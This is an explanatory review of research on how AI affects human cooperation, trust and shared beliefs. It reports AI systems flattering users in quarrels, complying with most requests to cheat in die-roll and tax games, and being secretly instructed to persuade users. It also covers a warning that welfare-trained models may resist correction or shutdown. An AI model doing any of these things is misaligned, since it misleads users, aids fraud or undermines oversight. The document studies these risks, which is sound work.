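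Many of these opinions also seem weak, because answers vary a lot between surveys, and people with firm convictions would probably answer more consistently. In the Sentience Institute's latest results, 69% supported a ban on creating sentient AI. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, only 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. The growing fear of AI since 2024 can't explain the whole difference, since earlier research using the institute's questions had already found majority support for a ban. Caviola cites one survey in which 44% said AI could never have feelings and another in which only 24% said sentient AI was impossible.

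Little evidence so far suggests that opinions about AI minds follow party or religion. In 2021, the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* found that age, gender, a vegan diet and having seen more stories about AI consistently predicted concern for AI, while religiosity and political orientation predicted only some of the answers. The survey was done before ChatGPT, so its findings may be out of date.

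*AI Principles* (2026), a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely American voters, found that 73% preferred a statement that included denying AI "legal rights like people", while 13% preferred one favouring innovation over regulation. The first statement also promised people control over their data and protection from manipulation, so some may have chosen it for those reasons. The sample was 36% Democrats and 37% Republicans, so at least a quarter of the respondents from each party must have chosen the first statement, but not necessarily a majority of either.

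*AI and Consciousness* (2026) warns that views about AI minds, which are fluid now, may soon become fixed. Gault reports that almost 70% of Americans say most people important to them think AI can't have feelings. Someone who privately disagrees may keep quiet until others speak up. If a few respected people said publicly that their AI had feelings, many more might do the same. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, told Gault that he expects a growing divide between people who care for AI and people who flatly oppose it.

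### The dispute over welfare and personhood

Prominent people and companies were already taking sides in late 2026. On October 8, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the rule covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. Such a rule can be sensible under uncertainty because it prevents a possible harm while restricting users very little.

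Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In 2025, he called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous", as quoted by Dreksler and colleagues. In December 2026, he argued that models which learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). A model that puts its own interests first might resist being corrected or shut down.

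His warning is mainly about what companies teach their models. Researchers could test it by training two otherwise identical models, telling only one that its welfare matters, and comparing how readily each accepts being shut down. The warning is a weaker objection to a rule about users' behaviour, unless models also learn from the rule. Anthropic could reply that a company that refuses to consider whether its models have interests can't rule out that it is mistreating them.

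*Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* notes that Pope Leo XIV discussed AI consciousness in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. Later, on October 30, he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight.

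Legal personhood means being able to have legal rights and duties, such as owning property or being sued. If the AI agent that emptied the bank account were a legal person, the bank might tell the customer to sue the agent, which may have no money. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, strong majorities of both groups thought an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions. That view could make it easier for a company to shift the blame onto its AI.

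But personhood need not have this effect. Companies are legal persons, though nobody thinks they feel pain. Courts can sometimes hold a company's directors responsible as well as the company itself. In the same way, a law could let an AI own property while keeping its maker liable for damage the AI does. Protecting AI from cruelty doesn't require personhood, since many countries protect animals without making them legal persons.

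Idaho passed a law denying legal personhood to AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. Both laws also deny it to animals and parts of the natural environment, so they are not simply a reaction to chatbots. A legislature can pass such a law without deciding whether AI feels anything. The law settles who can sue and who can be made to pay, but it won't satisfy someone who believes their AI companion is suffering.

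Anthropic's and the Pope's positions are therefore more compatible than they seem. Anthropic's rule gives its models no legal rights, and someone can support it while holding humans responsible for everything AI does. Someone who is sure that models feel nothing might still support the rule to stop users from practising cruelty they could later direct at people. Societies often cooperate on rules their members support for different reasons. Leila and Omar may never agree about their father's chatbot, but they could agree that companies should ask the whole family before erasing such a chatbot.

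### Machines and religious belief

AI might also weaken shared belief in a god who sees what people do and punishes wrongdoing. Many religions teach that such a god exists, and some researchers think this belief helps strangers cooperate. In the reputation model of Lie-Panis and colleagues, people cooperate more readily when others are more likely to observe them. Belief in a god who sees everything would have a similar effect, even when no other person is watching.

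In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues linked exposure to robots and AI with falling religiosity across countries, metropolitan areas and individuals. They suggest that people turn to religion partly for help with problems they can't solve, and feel less need for it as machines solve more of them.

The link between automation and religion is plausible but uncertain. Places with many robots differ from other places in education and many other ways, and controlling for a few of these differences doesn't account for the rest. Religion was also declining in much of Europe long before modern AI.

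It is even less clear that losing religion makes people cooperate less. Denmark and Sweden are among the least religious countries in the world, yet their people are among the most likely to say they trust strangers. Reliable courts and public services may encourage cooperation there, as fear of God does elsewhere. Countries without such institutions could lose more cooperation if religion declines. Religion can also restrict cooperation if believers are generous mainly to people who share their faith.

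Even if automation contributes to religious decline and that decline reduces cooperation, the combined effect could be small. If automation caused a fifth of a country's religious decline, and the whole decline reduced cooperation by 5%, automation would have reduced cooperation by 1%. Today's AI would account for only part of that.

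## Do people cooperate less once AI is involved?

People's opinions about minds are only a rough guide to whether they will cooperate when it requires a sacrifice. Some researchers have tested behaviour more directly, by giving people money to share, asking them about real quarrels, or offering them a chance to cheat. Their experiments cover four ways AI might reduce cooperation: people may cooperate less with others who could be using AI, take advice from AI that flatters them, turn to AI instead of to one another, or let AI act for them.

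### When others might be using AI

In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) ran two online games with 241 volunteers from the University of Bonn's participant pool. Some participants learned that nobody in their group of four could use AI. Others learned that they couldn't use it but that some of their group might. A third set could use AI.

In a public goods game with the same payoffs as the earlier example, people in groups without AI gave an average of 9.53 of their 20 tokens. Those who knew that others might use AI gave 7.39, which is 22% less. (Atella-Suri and Kube put the gap at 29% because they divide it by the lower figure.)

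The other game was a weakest-link game, like four people writing a book that can't come out until the slowest has finished. Each player has 20 hours and decides how many to put into a joint project. Players earn one coin for each hour they hold back, and everyone also gets 1.6 coins for each hour put in by whoever contributed least.

| Your hours | Fewest hours from anyone else | You end with |
|---|---|---|
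| 20 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

Even a selfish player should work hard here if everyone else does, so the choice depends on how confident the player is in the others. If a player expects each of the other three to choose either 20 hours or none, choosing 20 pays better on average only if the chance that all three choose 20 is above 62.5%. If they decide independently, each has to be more than about 85% likely to choose 20, so a slight doubt about each person is enough to make hard work the worse choice.

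Atella-Suri and Kube predicted that the possibility of AI would increase effort in this game, because AI could point out that everyone does best by choosing 20. Instead, average effort was 18% lower, at 10.40 hours compared with 12.62.

Participants also said how much they would give to the common pot for each amount the others might give on average. Conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, made up 73% of participants in groups without AI and 80% in groups where others might use it, a difference that could easily be chance. In both kinds of group, about one in eight people never gave anything. So the possibility of AI weakened cooperative people's response to others but didn't make them selfish. For each extra token the others gave, conditional cooperators gave about 0.80 more, compared with 0.94 in groups without AI.

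People who knew that others might use AI also thought the group would consider a smaller contribution appropriate, 6.61 tokens compared with 8.64 in groups without AI. But they didn't reliably expect the others to give less. They felt less close to the other players, at 5 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.2. They may have given less because they felt less obliged to strangers who might be asking an AI what to do.

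The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Judging by the published averages, if AI made no difference, gaps at least this large in either direction would still occur about 7% of the time for contributions and 5% for effort. Some participants may also have cooperated less because they resented being banned from using AI when others might not be. Resentment is probably not the whole explanation, because people who could use AI themselves gave only 7.06 tokens, though some of them may have followed a chatbot's advice.

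The advice differed between chatbots. Atella-Suri and Kube put the games to two chatbots 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing to the common pot 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended no hours 81 times and Gemini recommended all 20 hours 95 times. Whether to be wary of a partner who uses AI may therefore depend on which chatbot they use.

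### When people know a machine is deciding

In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 participants played five two-player games. ChatGPT sometimes made a player's decision instead of only giving advice. That player still received the money, so anyone who refused to cooperate with ChatGPT was hurting a person.

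| Share of participants who | When a person decided for the partner | When ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Made the most common choice in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

In a stag hunt, as in a two-person weakest-link game, both players do best if they both cooperate, but neither wants to cooperate alone. In the fifth game, people offered their partner a slightly smaller share of the money if ChatGPT would decide whether to accept the offer.

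Participants said they found AI less trustworthy than people, and cared less about equality when AI decided for their partner. Adjusting ChatGPT's decisions to the partner's stated preferences didn't help. The usual reason for giving a machine less, that it has no use for money, doesn't apply here.

Cooperation didn't fall, however, when participants couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. Those others handed over 41% of their decisions to it.

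This result conflicts with Atella-Suri and Kube's. It deserves more weight on the effect of suspicion alone, because it compares nearly 1,000 people, while theirs compares 161. It also fits Zhu and Molnar's email experiment, which found little suspicion of undisclosed AI use. But the two game experiments took place at least a year apart, and people may have become more wary of AI in that time.

There is stronger evidence that people cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was deciding, since this happened in all five games. But participants stated side by side what they would do with a person and what they would do with ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

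Together, these results suggest that a law requiring AI to be labelled, like the one Dennett wanted, could lower cooperation in labelled encounters, even when a real person stands to lose. The law might still be worthwhile if it let people trust everything without a label.

Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. Atella-Suri and Kube describe one by Shen and colleagues (2025) in which giving one player an AI assistant did not significantly change how often people cooperated, although players without an assistant saw their assisted partners as less warm and more competitive. In an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more with bots than with other people, but not when they knew they were playing with bots.

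*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that people extend cooperative norms to groups that include AI agents, and that members' behavior matters more than whether they are human or AI. If so, people may be wary of AI in a single encounter with a stranger but relax once they have seen how their partners behave. Neither Atella-Suri and Kube nor Dvorak and colleagues could detect this, because their participants didn't get to know their partners over repeated rounds.

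### Advice that takes your side

AI can also affect cooperation by advising people about their relationships. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with or flatter users too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

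Cheng and colleagues then tested how such advice affects people. In one study, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed that they should apologise, try to make things better, and change their own behaviour.

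With the flattering AI, people were 28% less willing to repair the relationship in the imagined disputes and 10% less willing in the live chats. They also felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by 62% and 25% respectively. Cheng and colleagues published an expanded version in *Science* in 2026, and its three experiments with 2,405 people reached the same conclusion.

A modest drop in each person's willingness to apologise could matter more when both sides of a quarrel ask a chatbot. If either person's apology would end the quarrel, and each has a 50% chance of apologising, it ends 75% of the time. If the chatbot's flattery lowers each chance by 28%, to 36%, the quarrel ends only 59% of the time. If it lowers each chance by 10%, to 45%, the quarrel ends about 70% of the time. These examples treat rated willingness as the chance of an apology, which probably overstates the effect,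 since people don't do everything they say they should.

The comparison also exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. We can't tell either whether an apology was the right response, because the researchers heard only one side of each conflict.

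*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral AI that gave several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In an additional study with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. The study measured blame, not willingness to apologise, so it doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that much of the difference they found came from the critical chatbot.

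Flattery may also affect people's relationships over time. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans either to discuss personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI in 12 conversations over three weeks, or to use no AI for the study. By the end, those with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. However, they spent as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them.

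A separate experiment with 592 people suggests a reason for the lower satisfaction. After one conversation with the flattering AI, people expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand their problem (*d* = 0.18). Talking to people may seem like hard work to someone used to a listener who always agrees. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't check whether the later conversations were harder.

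AI advice can also encourage cooperation. Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Jobu Babin and Chauhan (2026) in which advice from generative AI increased contributions to a public good, although advice from people increased them more. Cheng and colleagues' results could also be encouraging, because a chatbot that told people they were wrong made them more willing to make amends.

People like flattery. Participants in both of Cheng and colleagues' original studies were 13% more willing to use the flattering AI again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best. Companies therefore have a reason to sell flattering AI, even though its advice makes reconciliation less likely.

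### Asking a machine instead of a person

Most people use chatbots for practical tasks, not for company. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe might otherwise have called their mother. To test whether this matters, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, assigned at random (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites.

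People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who gave it up for a day, but the effect was very small, at 0.10 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who went two weeks without AI would be less lonely about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The two-week group also met people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and reported slightly more social support.

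The effect on time spent socialising is less certain. The average difference over the two weeks was too small to rule out chance, though it grew over time. Mood, general well-being and hours worked did not reliably change.

Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. People who had gone without AI for longer also said they were still using it less, but records from those who shared their ChatGPT data didn't confirm this.

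Participants' accounts give some support to the idea that AI replaces human contact. About 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks said they had turned to other people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others said they were less distracted or had more free time, so part of the benefit may have come from less screen time. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

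If AI makes people lonely by replacing contact with other people, giving it up should help heavy users most, but the effect was no larger for people who used AI more each day. It was larger for people who had had an account longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Participants' expectations may also have affected the results, since they knew how long they had gone without AI and may have expected to feel better for it. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, so the people left in each group may have differed in other ways. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this. But about a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had broken the rules, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

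A workplace survey suggests a much larger effect. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) summarises an October 2026 article by Niederhoffer and colleagues, who surveyed more than a thousand desk workers in 20 industries. Those who turned to AI instead of a teammate reported at least 20% less trust in one another and at least 20% worse coordination.

But a survey like this can't show that AI caused the difference, because people who don't trust their colleagues have more reason to ask a chatbot. Suppose 100 workers in good teams rate trust at 8 out of 10, and 100 workers in bad teams rate it at 5. A quarter of those in good teams and three-quarters of those in bad teams ask AI for help. Workers who ask AI then rate trust 21% lower on average than the rest (5.75 versus 7.25), even though AI hasn't changed anyone's trust.

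Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing who would give up AI for longer, so their small effect is better evidence than the survey's large one. But the two studies measure different things, since an employee who stops using AI for two weeks may still work with a team that relies on it, while the survey may reflect habits that took longer to form. Atella-Suri and Kube cite experimental evidence from Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) that adding an automated co-worker to a team lowered trust and effort and caused more coordination failures, even when the machine did better work than people.

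People can also need less help from each other without becoming less willing to give it. If a chatbot answers a colleague's question, I lose a chance to help, but my colleague still gets the answer and I save time. This is harmful only if small favours maintain a relationship that people later need for something a chatbot can't do. Neither the experiment nor the survey tested whether people who rely on AI help one another less when it matters.

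### Letting a machine do the cheating

People who would feel bad about lying may be more comfortable letting a machine do it for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in which people saw a die roll and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

When people reported ten rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to let a simple program report for them, and honesty then depended on how they instructed it:

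| How people reported the rolls | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | about 95% |
| Told the program exactly what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out the lie. Someone can turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the program, without writing an instruction as plainly dishonest as "report a six whenever I roll a one".

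The size of the effect with the dial, however, may partly reflect the dial's design. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14% of the time. Some may also have picked a middle setting without thinking of it as a lie. The effect is probably real, because Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how much people overstated the rolls and when they changed the labels on the dial.

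People now usually instruct AI in ordinary language, so researchers can compare requests to a machine with requests to a person. In the die-roll game, 390 people asked AI and human helpers for about the same amount of cheating. But across that game and a similar one about taxes, human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll game and 60% in the tax game.

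AI could increase cheating without making anyone more dishonest. If 100 people ask for help with a fraud, perhaps 60 to 75 human helpers will refuse as a matter of conscience. A machine that refuses far less often makes the fraud easier to carry out. However, the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and companies can train newer ones to refuse. The most effective remedy in the experiments was to end each request with an explicit ban on the particular lie, which is hard to do for every possible fraud.

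The tax game is closer to ordinary cooperation. Participants earned money for a task and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they asked human helpers to declare 85.0% of the income and machines to declare 82.9%, which would give the Red Cross about 2.5% less. The difference is small, but it would be a lot of money in a national tax system. Most participants in both games (74%) said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, which would limit the harm if people act on that preference.

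### Delegation that helps

Handing a decision to a machine can also make people more cooperative. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes an experiment in which groups had to work together to avoid a shared loss, as countries must to limit climate change. Groups were more successful when people chose an autonomous agent to decide for them, because they tended to choose agents that acted in the whole group's interest. ULB Machine Learning Group's *Combining people and machines* reports that delegation increased cooperation and coordination.

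Nesta suggests that people who delegate may think further ahead, or worry less that others will cheat them. Choosing an agent is also a kind of commitment, because it can't change course mid-game out of fear or greed. Participants in the study by Köbis and colleagues had no such reason to be honest, because they could earn more by cheating without hurting anyone in their group. Machines seem to help most when people want to cooperate but doubt that they or others will follow through.

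Agents that learn by trial and error may behave less well than agents that people choose for their fixed rules. In *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), learning algorithms tended to cooperate less than people did in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, especially when cooperation was risky.

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023) found that two kinds of driving assistance had opposite effects on cooperation. In the experiment, 150 pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a game where one often had to give way to the other. Automatic braking made people more likely to give way. Automatic steering made them less likely to, and pairs failed to develop turn-taking. Drivers with automatic braking still had to work out between themselves who went first, while automatic steering decided this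 for them. The title of a later study by Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), describes a similar loss of reciprocity.

### Populations of people and machines

Researchers use evolutionary game theory to study what happens when AI agents become a regular part of society, because an experiment with a few people can't show this. The theory models how behaviour spreads when people copy others who do well. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that add AI agents with fixed behaviour to a population of people who adapt. In some of these models, a small share of agents that always cooperate is enough to keep cooperation stable.

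This result depends on how people decide whom to copy. Suppose helping someone takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other person 4, and 10% of the population are AI agents that help everyone. Because the agents help selfish and generous people alike, a selfish person still earns 1 point more per encounter than a generous one. If people mostly copy whoever earns most, selfishness spreads, and the agents only make selfish people better off. If people copy others with little regard to earnings, they will sometimes copy the agents, whose behaviour never changes, and helping can gradually spread.

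Agents that consider reputation can do more. Suppose they help only those with a record of helping. A generous person then gains 4 whenever they meet such an agent, while a selfish person gains nothing. Since a generous person gives up 1 in each encounter, helping is worthwhile if more than 25% of the population is this selective. If 20% of the population are people who already behave this way, agents would need to make up only a little over 5%. Han and colleagues report that such agents can set off large-scale cooperation in models where people's reputations are known.

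A press release on EurekAlert! describes a related model by Adami and colleagues, in which agents that stand firm against bad behaviour may promote cooperation better than agents that are always good.

By the same reasoning, AI could make cooperation collapse. If selective people make up 27% of a population and a tenth of them hand their decisions to agents that ignore reputation, their share falls to about 24% and people no longer gain by helping.

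Han and colleagues point out that these models usually treat AI agents as independent, whereas one company may control millions of real agents, and those agents may serve competing interests. A customer who pays for an assistant to negotiate a lower price may not want one that is generous to strangers. People in the experiment Nesta describes did choose agents that worked for the group, but they all stood to lose if the group failed.

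## Do shared beliefs break apart, become uniform, or hold?

Cooperation often depends on people believing the same things, such as who has cheated and what the law requires. Some writers fear that AI will drive people's beliefs apart by agreeing with whatever each person already thinks. Others fear that it will make everyone's beliefs the same, because over a billion people now put their questions to a handful of similar models.

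Separate pictures of the world would directly harm cooperation. Anna and Ben fell out because they disagreed about one man's honesty, and they would quarrel much more often if each had a chatbot that took their side. A town will struggle to pay for a flood wall if half its people believe the river has never flooded.

People with uniform beliefs can act together, but they risk all making the same mistake. If five councillors each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a bridge is safe, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 84% of the time. If all five follow the same AI, which is right 80% of the time, each councillor becomes more accurate but the council becomes less accurate, and no one objects when the AI is wrong. People who think alike may also come up with fewer new ways to cooperate, such as using detectives to guard village forests, as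 villages in Japan did.

### Chatbots that agree with everyone

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have documented sycophancy in several language models, and that training models on people's preferences may reinforce it. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot came away more convinced that they had been right.

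Flattery from chatbots can drive people apart even if they reason well. Say Mia is 60% sure that a new vaccine is safe, Jon is 60% sure that it isn't, and both think their chatbot is right 80% of the time. If it agrees with each of them, each should become about 86% sure of their own view. They were close to undecided and are now far apart. Their only mistake was not knowing that the chatbot would have agreed with anything. If they had known that, its agreement should not have changed their minds.

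AI could plausibly divide people by flattering them, but the experiments on flattery are weak evidence about its effect on beliefs about vaccines or elections, because they mostly concern personal quarrels, where there is often no fact to look up. Chatbots can also correct false beliefs when instructed to, as they did in the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but few people will give their own chatbot that instruction.

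### Calling real evidence fake

AI fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim the video is a deepfake, and that claim becomes more believable as people see more fakes. Researchers call the politician's benefit the "liar's dividend."

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's *The Liar's Dividend* (2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about real scandals and possible responses from the politician involved. Falsely calling the story misinformation won the politician more support than apologising or staying silent. This worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and it did not lower people's general trust in the media.

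The result for video is reassuring but may be out of date, because these experiments ended before anyone could cheaply make a convincing AI video. If video loses its special standing, voters will also lose some common knowledge, because those who believe a recording will no longer be sure that others do.

### AI as a persuader

Companies and campaigns could also use AI to change beliefs on purpose. This might make beliefs more uniform if one company pushed the same view on all its users, or more divided if rival campaigns each tried to influence their own supporters.

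In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is. In three of their experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The figures below compare these participants with people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

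| Who did the persuading | Average change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to research them, and later practised against the AI that had beaten them. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

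The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader gave them false information. An AI that makes many false claims could therefore be very persuasive.

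In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

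### A hidden campaign that barely worked

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

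The secret campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The secret campaign's true effect could be anywhere from nothing to nearly 4 points, which is still far below 21.

This is compatible with the finding that AI out-persuades experts. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what happens when someone spends about 14 minutes discussing an issue with an AI that is trying to change their mind. Velez and colleagues also found that an AI rarely gets the chance to persuade. In their study, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, it had raised the subject with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the app. Even then, the share never reached 40%.

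The secret campaign did not reach everyone, but that explains only part of the gap. On the researchers' full scale of support for basic income, the campaign had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Among the people it reached, the campaign's effect was about 0.07, twice as large but still only a fifth of the open conversation's. One likely reason for the remaining difference is that the hidden arguments were shorter. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation on another subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

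Timing probably matters too. Participants in the open conversation gave their opinions straight afterwards, whereas many in the other group had last read a hidden argument weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for a hidden argument in the final 24 hours, the secret campaign's effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure. If the 21-point change faded as the changes did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, much of it would have disappeared within months.

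A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, but users might notice. Even with this restrained version, participants were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it, though they didn't use it any less during the study.

A small effect could still decide a close vote. If 30% of voters used such a chatbot and it moved 1% of them from one side to the other, the margin between the sides would change by 0.6 percentage points. A company might get a larger effect by training a model to be persuasive, which Velez and colleagues didn't try. But they chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they would expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

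### Why individuals gain and groups lose variety

People could become more alike by letting AI do their creative work, even if it doesn't try to persuade them of anything. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) compare people who use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but still doing most of the work, with people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result. The researchers ask whether substitution could cause "cultural collapse", in which people vary and innovate less and culture builds on itself more slowly.

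In the model, each learner copies the most skilled person they can find. Most learners end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few end up more skilled through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. Progress therefore depends on the typical copying error and on how much learners' results vary. AI reduces both, and substitution reduces them most.

Under the distribution that Zhong and colleagues use, the best of *N* learners improves on the previous best by an average of *β*(ln *N* + 0.58) − *α*, where *α* is the typical error and *β* is the spread. The average learner falls short of the person they copied by *α* − 0.58*β*. The table uses 1,000 learners, with *α* = 5 and *β* = 1 before AI. As in one of the paper's comparisons, complementary use of AI cuts *α* by 20% and *β* by 5%, while substitution halves both.

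| How everyone uses AI | Average learner falls short by | Best skill rises each generation by |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| As a complement | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| As a substitute | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Each learner does best by substituting, whatever the others do, because anyone can copy the best discovery. But if everyone substitutes, skill improves less than half as fast as it would with complementary use. Variety is therefore like the common pot in the public goods game. In the paper's simulations, populations that substituted were ahead at first, but those that adopted complementary use overtook them after 18 generations of learning.

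When everyone could learn from everyone else, substitution took over. Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups, one with no AI users at first, one with a few complementary users, and one with a few substituters. People copied the AI habits of those who did better than they did, mostly within their own group. This slowed substitution long enough for the complementary group to pull ahead, and the other groups then copied its habits. Complementary use spread this way in one simulation where 85% of contact was within groups, but across 100 runs it spread only when that share was above about 90%.

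Real groups rarely seem that separate. Designers in Lagos and Lima can use the same chatbot and see each other's work within minutes. But schools and publishers can require people to write their own first drafts, without waiting for competition between groups to select better habits.

The model's assumption that AI reduces variety has some support. Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI made individual writers more creative but their work more alike. They acknowledge that the model's theory of how culture progresses has had little direct testing. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up learning. If substituters got through three generations in the time complementary users took for one, they would progress faster in the example above, even with less variety.

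### When people stop learning

People also add to common knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. A programmer who spends a day on a rare fault may post the solution for others. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI makes that work unnecessary.

They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Their basic model has four main assumptions:

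- Knowing about a particular case is useless without general knowledge.
- Learning produces both kinds of knowledge, but people ignore the benefit to others when they decide how much to learn.
- AI gives advice about particular cases and adds nothing to general knowledge.
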